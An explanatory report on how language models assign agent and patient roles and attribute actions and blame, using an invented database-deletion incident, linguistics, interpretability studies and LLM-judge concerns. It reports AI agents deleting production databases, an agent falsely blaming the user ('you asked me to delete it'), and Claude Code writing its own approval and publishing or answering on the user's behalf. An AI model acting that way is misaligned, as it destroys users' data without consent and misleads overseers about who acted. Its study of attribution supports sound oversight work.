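# Who did what to whom: how AI models attribute actions, harm and responsibility

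## What attribution requires and why it might fail

Attribution means determining who did something, to whom or to what, at whose request and with what result. Courts and accident investigators do this, and language models now do it too. A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word, and that can answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. People ask these models to review the records that other AI systems leave behind, or to explain their own recent actions. Both tasks go wrong if the model confuses who did what.

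### An invented incident

The incident in the next paragraph is an invention, though real ones resemble it.

A small company keeps its customers' bookings in a live production database and dummy records in a separate test database. A user at the company asks an AI agent to clean up the test database. An AI agent is a language model that works over many steps, using tools to open files, run commands and read the results. The agent starts a subagent, a separate model instance for a single task, and tells it to find the address in the configuration file for testing and delete the old records there. Weeks earlier, an engineer had mislabeled that file, and the address in it belongs to the production database. The subagent connects to that address, deletes the bookings and reports that the cleanup is complete. When customers start to complain, the user asks the AI agent what happened, and it replies,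 "you asked me to delete it".

In July 2025, an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody should change anything (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. Accounts of the PocketOS case disagree about which cause to emphasize. A summary labelled "AI generated" in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) traces the loss to the agent's misreading of a routine task. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, quoted in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, denied that this was a story about "one bad agent" and pointed to an industry that connects AI agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards.

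Replies like "you asked me to delete it" also occur in real use. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding agent for the five worst errors in a draft article. The model listed them, wrote a message saying, in effect, that the errors were intentional and that it should publish, and then published the article. When Dwyer asked about this, it answered, "Ha, no that was your message!"

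"Agent" has two meanings in this field. Software people use it for a system like the one above, which this report always calls an "AI agent". Linguists use it for the participant who does the action in an event. This report calls that participant's role "the agent role", and the role of the participant acted on "the patient role". An AI agent can fill either role. For example, it fills the patient role in "the engineer restarted the AI agent".

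### Five questions

The incident raises five questions that are easy to run together.

1. Who acted on what? The subagent deleted the production data. The AI agent with which the user was talking did not run the command, and the test database is untouched.
2. Who gave the instruction? The user asked for a cleanup of the test database. The AI agent wrote the instruction that the subagent followed. Nobody asked for the production data to go.
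3. What caused the loss? The delete command brought it about. So did the wrong label on the file, since with the right label the same command would have emptied the test database.
4. Who came to harm? The customers who lost their bookings did, and so did the company. The production data fill the patient role in the deletion, but a database has no interests for a deletion to damage.
5. Who is to blame? That depends on what each party knew and could have prevented, and on whether it has an excuse, which can reduce blame even where responsibility remains. The engineer made a slip, the subagent trusted a label, and the AI agent passed on a destructive job without asking for a check. The user made a reasonable request.

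The AI agent's reply is false but close to the truth. The user did ask for a deletion, so a reviewer who checks only whether the user made a request will find one. But the user asked for the test data to be deleted, while "it" in the reply refers to the production data, and the reply says "me" where it should say the subagent.

If the reviewer believes the reply, they will think the live bookings were deleted because the user ordered it. That seems to explain the deletion fully, so the reviewer blames the user and doesn't count the mislabelled file as a cause. The company reprimands the user but doesn't fix the file, so the next cleanup empties the production database again.

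A mistake about who acted can also lead to a mistake about who knew what. A reviewer who thinks the AI agent issued the delete command will probably assume that it saw the address in the file, and will judge it for ignoring something it never saw. A reviewer who is wrong about what the command deleted may also be wrong about whether there was any harm, because if the subagent deleted only test records, nobody lost anything and there is nobody to blame. Some mistakes are harmless. If the AI agent had started two subagents with the same instruction, a reviewer who named the wrong one could still reach the right finding about the file.

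People can also make errors by reasoning backwards from a harm to its cause. *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) describes "dyadic completion", in which people who see a sufferer look for a culprit. The review *A feminine advantage in the domain of harm* describes a related idea, moral typecasting, in which people who have recognised someone as a victim are less likely to recognise the same party as a perpetrator. A reviewer who sees the company as the victim might therefore be slow to count its own engineer among the causes. Research on people cannot establish whether models share these habits.

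### How a model receives a conversation

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a language model's input as a single stream of text, which labels divide into roles. Each labelled stretch is a turn. A user turn normally holds what the person typed, an assistant turn what the model produced, and a tool turn what came back from a command or a search. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, the application around the model sets the label, while the model generates the content. The spec also lets developers use the user label as a catch-all for other data they want to supply. A user label is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the user wrote the text.

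The labels also indicate how much authority each message has. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a "chain of command" for deciding which instruction to follow when several conflict. If a model mistakes its own words for the user's, it gives them authority they do not have.

Subagents make attribution harder because they split one job across several conversations. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers, explains that a subagent normally starts without the earlier conversation. The parent agent passes it a prompt and gets back only its final message, while the subagent's tool calls and their results stay in its own conversation. In the invented incident, the AI agent had its own instruction and the words "cleanup complete", but not the contents of the file or the delete command, so its account of the deletion was partly a guess. The full transcript, which records messages,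 tool calls and results in order, can contain more than the AI agent received. In Anthropic's software, messages from inside a subagent include a field that links them to the call that started it, so a reviewer with that transcript could work out who ran the command.

A language model processes text through a stack of hidden layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers for every word or piece of a word, and the next layer revises the list. Each number is the activity of one hidden unit. GPT-2 Small, an early model, has 12 layers of 768 units each, while the smallest version of the later Llama 2 has 32 layers of 4,096. Attention heads move information between words. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) explains that each head assigns weights for how much one word should draw on each of the others, and that the word's new representation is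 a weighted combination of them. For the word "deleted", a head might put most of its weight on the noun that names the deleter. Developers don't build in a way to track who did what, so if a model does track it, it learned to in training, and researchers have to look for how.

### Models that judge other models

A company that runs thousands of AI agents cannot have people read every transcript, so it may use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades or classifies the output or transcript of another model, or its own. Someone might give the judge the transcript of the database incident and ask whether the AI agent followed its instructions. To answer well, the judge has to work out who instructed whom, even though the question does not mention it.

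Mistaken attributions are harder to notice in a reward model than in an LLM judge. To make a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers, mark the preferred answer in each pair, and train a model to give the preferred answers higher scores. They then use the scores to train another model to produce answers that score well. A reward model might compare "you asked me to delete it" with "my subagent deleted the production data, and I did not check the file first", but it returns only a number for each. An LLM judge can at least write down whom it holds responsible, so a reader can check the attribution.

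### The argument

The worry about these systems can be put as an argument with three premises.

1. Judgments of harm and blame take an assignment of roles as input.
2. Models sometimes get that assignment wrong.
3. Later steps do not reliably correct the error.

Therefore some judgments of harm and blame will be wrong for this reason.

The conclusion is modest, and it follows only if the premises hold in the same cases. A model might confuse roles only in odd sentences that no reviewer would give it, or only where the confusion doesn't change the verdict. Let *e* be the share of cases in which a model misassigns a role, *c* the share of those errors that later steps catch, and *d* the share of uncaught errors that turn a right verdict into a wrong one. The rate of wrong verdicts from misassigned roles is *e* × (1 − *c*) × *d*. In a made-up example, a judge reads 10,000 transcripts and misassigns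 a role in 400, later steps catch 300 of the errors, and half of the remaining 100 turn a right verdict into a wrong one, which leaves 50 wrong verdicts. If *e* or *d* is zero, or *c* is one, there are none. The argument alone is no reason to think the number of wrong verdicts is large, so the evidence for each premise matters.

Premise 1 has considerable support in the case of people. Gray and colleagues propose that moral judgment rests on a mental template of two minds, an intentional agent and a suffering patient. (A moral agent can do good or evil, and a moral patient can benefit or suffer. The bookings database fills the patient role in a sentence but is not a moral patient.) *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy* (2007) instead proposes an inborn moral faculty modelled on grammar, but it too derives moral judgments from the causes and consequences of actions. In a brain-scan study described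 in Neuroscience News' *Building New Thoughts*, the neuroscientists Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene had people read sentences such as "the baby kicked the grandfather" and "the grandfather kicked the baby". Both sentences use the same words, so the difference has to come from the roles. Activity in a language region that encodes who did what to whom predicted responses in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion.

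*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* objects that the template theory treats an agent and a patient as necessary and sufficient for a moral situation, when decades of research show that people's categories shift with context. Premise 1 can still hold if the objection is right, because it concerns only judgments about harm and blame, not all of morality.

The harder problem is that models may not judge as people do. A model could blame the AI agent in the database incident because "AI agent", "deleted" and "production" tend to occur together in stories where the AI is at fault. Its verdict would then not depend on the roles, so an error about them would not affect it. Premise 1 therefore needs support from experiments that keep the words of a case fixed, swap who did what, and check whether the model's verdict changes accordingly. The evidence would be stronger if altering the role information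 inside the model also changed the verdict.

Testing premise 2 requires cases where guessing does not work. In ordinary text, common sense often supplies the answer. If a sentence mentions a boy, a ball and a kick, the boy probably did the kicking. Denning and colleagues therefore used reversible sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author", where either person could plausibly have saved the other, and compared the model's internal patterns for sentences with the same roles and with opposite ones. They looked at internal patterns because the answer to a direct question also depends on whether the model understands the question. But people who use an LLM judge rely on its answers, so those need testing too. Tests on transcripts also need cases where guessing fails. In most transcripts the user gives instructions and the AI agent acts, so a model that always assumed this would look competent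 until it was given a case like the database incident.

For conversations, premise 2 also requires knowing what labels the model received. In a later post, *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) suspected that the software around the model had labelled the model's own text as the user's, though some readers doubted this and pointed to similar reports from other interfaces and models. The user gets the same false sentence whether the software supplied a wrong label that the model read correctly, or the label was right and the model made the mistake.

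The most direct test of premise 3 would be to insert a wrong assignment early in a model's reasoning, keep the full transcript available to it, and count how often its final verdict is still correct. Less direct evidence comes from failure attribution, the task of identifying from a transcript which party and which step made a job fail. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating AI agents, with annotations naming the responsible party and the decisive step, and tested whether models could identify both. A poor score would be consistent with premise 3 but wouldn't establish it, because a model can get every role right and still lose track of events in a long log or reason badly about causes.

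Attribution also depends on how the failure step is defined. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which no feasible continuation could succeed, and attributes the failure to whichever AI agent acted at that step. In the invented incident, if the company had no backup, that step is the delete command and the failure is attributed to the subagent. A model could get full marks under this definition without mentioning the engineer who mislabelled the file weeks earlier, because the engineer is not one of the AI agents in the log.

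## Agent and patient roles in a sentence

In "The subagent deleted the bookings", the subagent is the agent and the bookings are the patient. Readers of English see this immediately, but linguists took a long time to work out what the two roles consist of, and experiments on how well language models track them have given mixed results.

### What agents and patients are

Grammar alone does not define the roles. The subject is a person in "the engineer broke the computer", a tool in "the hammer broke the computer", and the thing that ends up broken in "the computer broke". In 1968 the linguist Charles Fillmore proposed a small set of categories, which he called cases, for the role each participant plays in an event. The engineer is "agentive", the case of the (typically living) instigator of an action, and the hammer is "instrumental". The computer is "objective", Fillmore's most neutral case,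 in all three sentences.

Fixed categories have borderline cases. A storm that floods an office causes an event, but it isn't alive and intends nothing. In 1991 the linguist David Dowty proposed treating the roles as matters of degree. His "proto-agent" is a cluster of properties that includes acting voluntarily, being sentient, causing an event and moving. His "proto-patient" is a cluster that includes changing state and being affected by what another participant does. A participant with more of a cluster's properties is a better example of that role. Dowty used this to explain which participant becomes the subject when an active verb has both a subject and an object. It is normally the one with more proto-agent properties.

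This account works well for AI agents. The subagent caused the deletion and the bookings changed state, so the roles are clear even if the subagent has nothing like volition or sentience.

Much of the research on language models uses the labels of PropBank, a collection of sentences that people have labelled with roles. Each sense of a verb has its own numbered list of roles. For "eat", ARG0 is the eater and ARG1 is the meal. Across verbs, ARG0 is usually the agent and ARG1 the patient, while higher numbers cover other participants. The labels depend on a phrase's role rather than its position, so "the computer" is ARG1 in both "I broke the computer" and "the computer broke". Semantic role labelling is the task of finding the verb, the phrases that belong to it and the role of each phrase.

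### Sentences that hide the roles

In most English sentences the agent comes first, so a program that always picked the first noun as the agent would usually be right. Researchers therefore test models on sentences where the agent comes later or isn't mentioned.

| Sentence | Agent | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author. | the lawyer | the author |
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | the lawyer | the author |
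| It was the author who the lawyer saved. | the lawyer | the author |
| The computer broke. | none named | the computer |

The second sentence is passive. A passive sentence can also leave out the agent, as in "the bookings were deleted", and neither a person nor a model can tell from that sentence alone who deleted them. Passive wording may also affect how much people blame the agent. The third sentence is a cleft, which splits a statement in two to emphasise one participant. "It was the author who saved the lawyer" uses the same words as the third sentence but reverses the roles.

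Verbs such as "promise" and "persuade" cause a different difficulty, because the reader has to infer from them who is supposed to do the second action. In "the AI agent promised the user to delete the records", the verb "delete" has no subject of its own, but "promised" implies that the AI agent is supposed to do the deleting. In "the AI agent persuaded the user to delete the records", the user is supposed to do it. Linguists call the first pattern subject control and the second object control. Logs of AI agents often report who told whom to do something, so this difference matters when a reviewer wants to know whose job an action was.

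In any of these constructions, common sense alone isn't a reliable guide to who did what if the sentence is reversible. Some reversible sentences are neutral, such as those about the lawyer and the author, and a model that relied only on plausibility would get about half of them right. Others describe something possible but odd, such as "the boy tutored the nanny", and the same model would get nearly all of them wrong because the nanny is the more plausible tutor.

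*Event Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) tested whether five models released between 2018 and 2023 gave a plausible sentence a higher probability than the same sentence with its participants swapped. Guessing would favour the plausible version in 50% of pairs. When the swap made the event impossible ("the laptop bought the teacher"), the models favoured the plausible version in 93% to 98% of pairs, and people's ratings did so in 100%. When the swap only made the event unlikely, the figures were 74% to 84% for the models and 95% for people. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but even the largest, with 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), did not match people.

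This test mixes knowledge of roles with knowledge of the world. A model could correctly identify the boy as the tutor and still give the sentence a high probability, because it has no strong expectation about boys and nannies. To test knowledge of roles alone, researchers have to look inside the model or ask it directly.

### Roles inside the model

A claim that a model "represents" roles can mean three different things:

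- **The information is present.** Someone who reads the model's internal numbers can work out who acted.
- **It shapes the representation.** Sentences with the same roles end up with similar internal numbers.
- **The model uses it.** Its answer (or, for a reward model, its score) depends on the roles.

A model can contain information that it doesn't use, just as a hotel's database may contain every guest's date of birth while the program that sets room prices never reads it. Wrong verdicts depend directly only on the information the model uses, but evidence about what the model contains can help explain them.

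The first experiment by Denning and colleagues tested whether roles shape the representation. They wrote 94 active sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" and made four variants of each:

- same roles, same grammar, new words ("the attorney rescued the writer")
- same roles, passive ("the author was saved by the lawyer")
- opposite roles, same grammar ("the author saved the lawyer")
- opposite roles, passive, new words ("the attorney was rescued by the writer")

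They ran these sentences through four models: BERT and GPT-2 Small, with a little over 100 million parameters each, and Llama 2 and Persimmon, with 7 and 8 billion. All four had learned only to predict words and had no further training as assistants. For each sentence, they recorded the hidden-unit activity at the final full stop, or for BERT at a special marker that stands for the whole sentence. They then compared the variants with the original by cosine similarity, which for two lists of numbers *a* and *b* is *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|). It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

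The passive and the swapped sentence both reuse the original nouns and verb, so comparing them shows whether grammar or roles influence the representation more. In all four models, "the lawyer saved the author" was closer to "the author saved the lawyer", which reverses the roles, than to "the author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps them. Grammar therefore influenced the representation more than roles did, and this held across the models' layers.

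People did the opposite. The researchers asked 120 participants to rate pairs of sentences for similarity from 1 to 100, and kept the answers of 117. Each participant saw only one pair of each type, mixed with unrelated pairs to hide the study's purpose. Participants rated the passive about as similar to the original as the paraphrase with the same roles and grammar. They rated the swapped sentence no more similar to the original than the variant that changed the roles, the grammar and the words.

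The comparison between models and people is loose. Participants were asked to judge similarity and probably judged similarity of meaning, while a model's hidden units have to support word prediction, which depends heavily on grammar. Brain activity would be a closer counterpart to hidden units, and Denning and colleagues point out that earlier studies have found role information in it. Their first experiment also leaves open whether a few of the hidden units encode roles while the rest encode other things.

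The second experiment looked for roles in any part of the model. The researchers trained classifiers, small programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new ones. With the sentences of the first experiment, a classifier could have cheated. If two sentences have their nouns in opposite orders and only one contains "by", the roles are the same, and no understanding of roles is necessary to notice that. So the researchers wrote 1,200 new sentences in 12 structures, for which no single trick works. Examples are "the man gave the woman the milk", "the woman was given the milk by the man" and "it was the milk that was given to the woman by the man". Each structure also had a version in which the woman did the giving. (The researchers counted the receiver as the patient, though linguists often use a separate role, the recipient.)

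The classifier used the difference in hidden-unit activity between two sentences to predict whether their roles matched. The researchers trained it on ten sentence structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 ways of choosing those two. Most accuracies were below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged somewhere between 59% and 67%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures the researchers had held back. If the layer had a general code for who does the giving, accuracy should have been about the same for every structure. An accuracy of 32% suggests that the classifier had learned some feature of the training sentences that predicted the wrong answer in the new ones.

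The attention heads gave a clearer result. The researchers could test them only in BERT, because the test needed weights in both directions and in the other three models a word can draw only on earlier words. Using the best of BERT's 144 heads, the classifier reached 79%, and stayed between 78% and 80% however much the grammar of the two sentences differed. In this head, the verb gave more weight to the agent than to the patient in most structures, wherever they appeared in the sentence. In a parallel rating task, about 70% of people rated same-role pairs as more similar than opposite-role pairs, but the researchers hadn't asked them to sort sentences by role, so this doesn't show that BERT is better at it than people.

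Role information is therefore present in BERT's attention heads, but it has only a weak effect on the hidden units. The classifiers were linear, meaning they could only compute weighted sums, so they would have missed roles stored in a more complicated way. The experiment also did not test whether the model uses the role information, and a head can track the giver in a sentence without affecting the model's predictions.

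In *Do Language Models Learn Position-Role Mappings?*, Petty, Wilson and Frank (2022) had already found that BERT can apply some of what it learns about roles in one construction to another. They taught it two invented nouns, "thax" for things given and "ricket" for receivers, with a few active sentences such as "I gave the ricket a box". BERT then put both nouns in the right places in passives with "give" without a mistake. But the things that people give are mostly objects, and receivers are mostly people or animals. BERT might have learned only that a thax is an object and a ricket is a living thing, which would not help it tell a lawyer's role from an author's, since both are people.

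Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, tried to distinguish whether models have role information from whether they use it. They gave versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa (a relative of BERT) pairs of phrases such as "which customer the waitress served" and "which waitress the customer served". They measured the verb's surprisal, −log₂ *P*(verb | context), so a verb with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits and one with a probability of 1/32 has a surprisal of 5 bits. A model that uses the roles should give "served" a higher surprisal when the customer does the serving.

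GPT-2 Small showed no clear reaction to swapped roles. Larger models did better, but all the models reacted less to swapped roles than to a new noun that didn't fit, such as when an author hires readers instead of an illustrator. Yet one attention head in GPT-2 Small put, on average, over half of the verb's attention on its subject and less than a fifth on its object, even when the nouns swapped places. Lee and colleagues concluded that the models probably get the roles right but make poor use of them when predicting the verb.

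That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The researchers picked this head because it gave the most attention to subjects. In these sentences the subject also comes just before the verb, so a head that attended most to the nearest noun would produce the same figures. The attention heads that Denning and colleagues found are better evidence that the information is present, because they still tracked the agent when its position changed.

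Altering the role information inside a model tests more directly whether the model uses it. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) describes such experiments on very small models, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters. Switching off the units that respond to agents harmed performance in the smaller models but improved it in the larger ones. So a unit may respond to agents without helping the model, and findings about very small models may not hold for large ones.

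*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports more successful interventions on GPT-OSS, a much larger model whose parameters OpenAI has published. The analysis treats the model's internal state as a sum of "fillers", each tied to a "role". If ⊗ stands for an operation that combines two lists of numbers, the state for "the lawyer saved the author" would contain lawyer ⊗ agent + author ⊗ patient. The state for "the author saved the lawyer" would contain author ⊗ agent + lawyer ⊗ patient, which is a different sum. Without the roles, both sums would be lawyer + author.

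The researchers edited the internal state as if the input had been different, and checked whether the output changed to match. It did so 90% of the time on average across 31 types of edit, and 98% of the time when the edit swapped two numbers in an arithmetic expression. The "roles" in these experiments were structural positions, such as places in a sum or a list, not agents and patients. The result makes it more likely that a large model's answers depend on who did what to whom, but results on arithmetic can't establish that.

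### Roles in the model's answers

The other way to test use is to ask questions. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022), in *The Curious Case of Control*, gave eight models a sentence such as "Avery told Casey to come" and asked who came. "Tell" works like "persuade", so the right answer is Casey. They also used the passive and the verbs "promise" and "threaten". Crude rules for choosing a name would each produce their own pattern of right and wrong answers:

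| Sentence | Right answer | Pick the first name | Pick the nearest name | Pick the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avery told Casey to come. | Casey | wrong | right | right |
| Casey was told by Avery to come. | Casey | right | wrong | right |
| Avery promised Casey to come. | Avery | right | wrong | wrong |

The models fell into three groups. Three versions of GPT-Neo and the larger of two Jurassic models did well on "promise" and on the passive but worse on the active "told" sentence, which fits a rule of picking the first name. T5 and T0 did better on both forms of "told" than on "promise", which fits a rule of picking the patient. GPT-3 and the smaller Jurassic model did well on both active sentences but worse on the passive.

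The first group of models did better on the "promise" pattern, even though Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme found the "told" pattern about 50 times as often in a million sentences of web text, so greater exposure doesn't explain their results. (Children aged five to ten make the opposite mistake and read "promise" as if it were "told".) When the researchers began the prompt with questions and correct answers about who told whom, most models changed their answers significantly, so roles had some influence. Still, a good score on a single construction is weak evidence, because a model can get one by simply picking the first name.

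Later models do much better on ordinary text. Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin (2025), in *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for PropBank labels on 44,609 phrases, mostly agents and patients. When the prompt already marked the verb and the phrases, GPT-4o labelled 88% to 94% of them correctly, depending on the prompt. It did worst when it saw one phrase at a time, recognising 79% of the ARG0 phrases, against 95% when it labelled all the participants of a verb together. This may be because seeing the participants together stops a model from giving two of them the same role.

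The researchers also asked GPT-4o about Dowty's properties, such as whether a participant caused the event. Its answers fit his theory. It labelled 90.5% of the participants it marked as causing the event as ARG0 and only 6% as ARG1. It labelled 71% of those it marked as changing state as ARG1 and 8% as ARG0. This is evidence that its answers were consistent, not that they were accurate, especially since it gave both sets of answers in the same reply. In a set of 100 wrong role labels, only 56 came with a wrong answer about any property, so mistakes about properties did not reliably explain mistakes about roles.

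GPT-4o scored below 25% in another version of the test, where it had to find the verb, identify its sense, find the phrases and label them. The low score mostly reflects errors in where phrases begin and end, rather than confusion between agents and patients. A label counted as correct only if every earlier step matched the human annotation exactly, and GPT-4o found the exact boundaries of just 26% of the phrases. In one sentence it marked "to express its determination, the Chinese securities regulatory department" as the agent, while the annotators had marked only the department. A reader would say that it had found the right agent, but such errors are a real limitation for anyone who wants to automate PropBank annotation.

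Some of GPT-4o's other mistakes concern roles. One test sentence says of old wineskins that "they would break", which has the same pattern as "the computer broke". When Spaulding and colleagues asked only for role labels, GPT-4o labelled the wineskins as the agent. When they also asked about Dowty's properties, it got the sentence right, but across the whole dataset the extra questions usually lowered its accuracy. In one set of errors, half of the patients GPT-4o missed were the subjects of their sentences, a position normally filled by an agent.

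Most events in ordinary text are plausible, which makes it easier to work out who did what to whom. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested models with and without this help. They built sentences with up to six nested clauses, some plausible, such as "the cat that the dog chased meowed", and others with the same structure but odd content, such as "the waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". Without a separate reasoning stage, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 together got 75% of the "who did this to whom" questions right for plausible sentences and 60% for odd ones.

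The gap depended heavily on the length of the sentence and on whether the model reasoned before it answered. These are Claude's scores on the easier questions, which asked who did what:

| Nested clauses | Reasoning first? | Plausible | Odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 99% | 95% |
| 6 | no | 81% | 43% |
| 1 | yes | 100% | 99% |
| 6 | yes | 95% | 92% |

People rarely write sentences with six nested clauses, so the one-clause scores are a better guide to a typical log entry. With reasoning, Claude had little trouble with these questions on even the longest sentences. Models still made some errors when reasoning, however. For example, Gemini was asked who had read a mailman his rights and replied that no one in the sentence had, although the grammar clearly made it the teacher. The plausible and odd sentences also used different words, so part of the gap between their scores may come from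 unusual word combinations rather than trouble with the roles.

A second task can make short sentences difficult again. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) reports that several models more often took an implausible sentence to have a plausible meaning when they had to do a calculation task at the same time. GPT-4o had particular trouble with passives. Similarly, an LLM judge often has to work out who did what while applying a list of grading criteria, though no one has shown that grading has the same effect as arithmetic.

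People misread implausible passives too. In experiments by the psychologist Fernanda Ferreira, some readers of "the dog was bitten by the man" named the dog as the biter. In the brain recordings that Lee and colleagues used for comparison, people's first response to "served" is about the same whether the waitress or the customer does the serving, and the roles affect their expectations only after a delay. So an occasional error on an odd sentence doesn't show that a model or a person can't track roles. In a small pilot, Madhusudan and colleagues gave their own nested sentences to 24 volunteers, who got 83% of the questions right for a plausible sentence with one nested clause and 39% for one with three. They used only one sentence of each type at each length, so the exact figures mean little.

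People seem better than language models at carrying a verb from one construction to another. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes experiments with an invented verb, "blorked". People were about equally accurate on active and passive test sentences, while the language models were reliably less accurate on the passives. The experimenters chose nouns that made the meaning of "blorked" hard to guess, which left the relation between the active and passive forms as the main clue.

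### Tests on newer models

Most of these experiments used models that are small or old by current standards, and role-reversal tests on models from 2026 are rare. The most useful is *ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026), which tested eight publicly downloadable models that accept both pictures and text. Each of its 192 pictures shows one person in red and one in blue, with one doing something to the other, such as pushing or feeding. The researchers asked the models who was acting in the picture, who was acting according to a sentence, and whether the sentence matched the picture.

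Without a picture, the models' scores on English passives varied widely. Three larger models (Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B) named the right agent every time. Google's Gemma 4 12B, the only 2026 model of the eight, got 87.5%. Qwen3-VL-8B got 17% and MiniCPM-V-4.5 got 11%. Guessing would give 50%, so these two models must have systematically picked the wrong person, as they would if they took the first person in the sentence to be the agent. Each score is based on only 22 to 24 sentences. Qwen3-VL-8B did much better when it had to match English passives to a picture, so its low score is partly due to the form of the question.

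Abtahi and Maksud also ran three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for reference, and describe their scores as generally high, with some variation between languages. There appears to be no comparable published test of the other leading commercial models of 2026. Those models probably seldom confuse agent and patient in a short, clear sentence, since some much smaller models already get all of the English passives right. If so, the error rate *e* from the argument about wrong verdicts would be low for single sentences, but the rate would still be unknown for long transcripts, where the agent and the action may be many messages apart.

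The picture test also shows that a model can identify the agent correctly and still give the wrong answer. InternVL3.5-8B identified the agent in 99% of the pictures and in all the Japanese sentences that put the patient first, but it was right only 54.5% of the time when judging whether such a sentence matched the picture. Much of the problem was a tendency to answer "yes", which it did in 95% of cases. When the researchers required stronger evidence for a "yes", using a threshold they had set on other actions, its accuracy rose to 88%.

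An LLM judge with the same tendency might answer "yes" to "did the user order the deletion?" even if it would name the right party when asked who ordered it. Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. In one of the conditions where Qwen3-VL-8B did badly, an instruction to identify both agents before answering lowered its accuracy from 62.5% to 54%. Asking about the picture and the sentence in separate prompts and comparing the two answers outside the model raised accuracy to 99% for both Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B in their weakest conditions.

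## Who said or did what in a conversation

Authorship means who produced a given message or action in a conversation or log, whether the user, the model, a subagent or a tool. The grammar of "the lawyer saved the author" shows who did what, but the words "please deploy" don't show who wrote them. A model has to work that out mainly from the label on the turn. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have repeatedly caught it attributing its own words to them.

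### How labels reach the model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a chat template, a short piece of code, turns an application's list of messages into the single text the model reads. The template writes a special marker and the role's name before each message, and usually another marker after it. It then adds the marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues from there. When the model produces the marker that ends its turn, the software normally stops it and waits for the user.

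Without that stop, the model could go on to write the user's side of the conversation, since the most likely text after "Shall I commit this?" is an answer. Some of the reports below seem to conflict with the textbook's claim that modern models follow the format with "perfect consistency".

The "user" label also doesn't reliably mean that a person wrote the message. Anthropic's interface puts tool results inside user messages, as the examples in its *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* show. In *role='user' is mostly not human-typed*, sg4tech (2026) examined the logs of 88 Claude Code conversations and found that a person had plausibly typed only 13.3% of the 17,305 entries labeled "user". Nearly all the rest were tool results. These are one developer's logs, and the share depends on how heavily the AI agent uses tools. A second field identifies tool results, so a program can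 filter them out, but a reviewer who relied on the user label alone would be wrong about most of these entries. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, stores tool results separately.

Even a correct user label may not identify a person. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on shared assistants, describes systems in homes, care settings and cars that attached one person's history to another. Some voice assistants treated a bystander's words as the main user's and changed a request accordingly.

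### Three possible faults

Suppose an AI agent asks "Shall I delete the old records?", the user types nothing, and the agent goes ahead as if the user had agreed. At least three faults could cause this, and checking the exact text the model received would help to tell them apart.

| Fault | What went wrong | What the model's input contains |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled message | The software put text from another source in a user turn. | Words the user never typed, under a user label |
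| Ignored label | The model treated correctly labelled text as if it came from someone else. | The right label on every message |
| Invented user turn | The model wrote the user's answer itself. | An answer inside the model's own turn, often after the word "Human:" |

The faults can combine. An invented answer does no damage until the model, or the software, takes it for a real one.

Software sometimes mislabels where a message came from. In June 2026, Anthropic fixed a fault that made Claude Code treat deliveries from scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages from other programs) as keyboard input. After the fix, these deliveries could no longer approve a pending action in auto mode, in which Claude Code asks for permission less often. Another release that month fixed a similar problem. According to Context Studios' *Claude Code 2.1.166*, a message that one Claude session passed to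 another could previously inherit the user's authority.

Developers can add a system message, which has more authority than a user message, in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic has documented that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 sometimes ignore such a message if it comes straight after a tool result, even though it is correctly labelled. Anthropic explains that it trained these models to resist instructions hidden in tool results, so they can mistake the system message for untrusted text.

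### The reported cases

Dwyer described two cases in January 2026. One was the unwanted publication, in which Claude Code told itself to publish a draft full of typos. In the other, Claude Code failed to find some cheap flights and asked whether to search again. It then answered "That's enough, thanks!" on Dwyer's behalf and promised that "I" would check the missing routes by hand.

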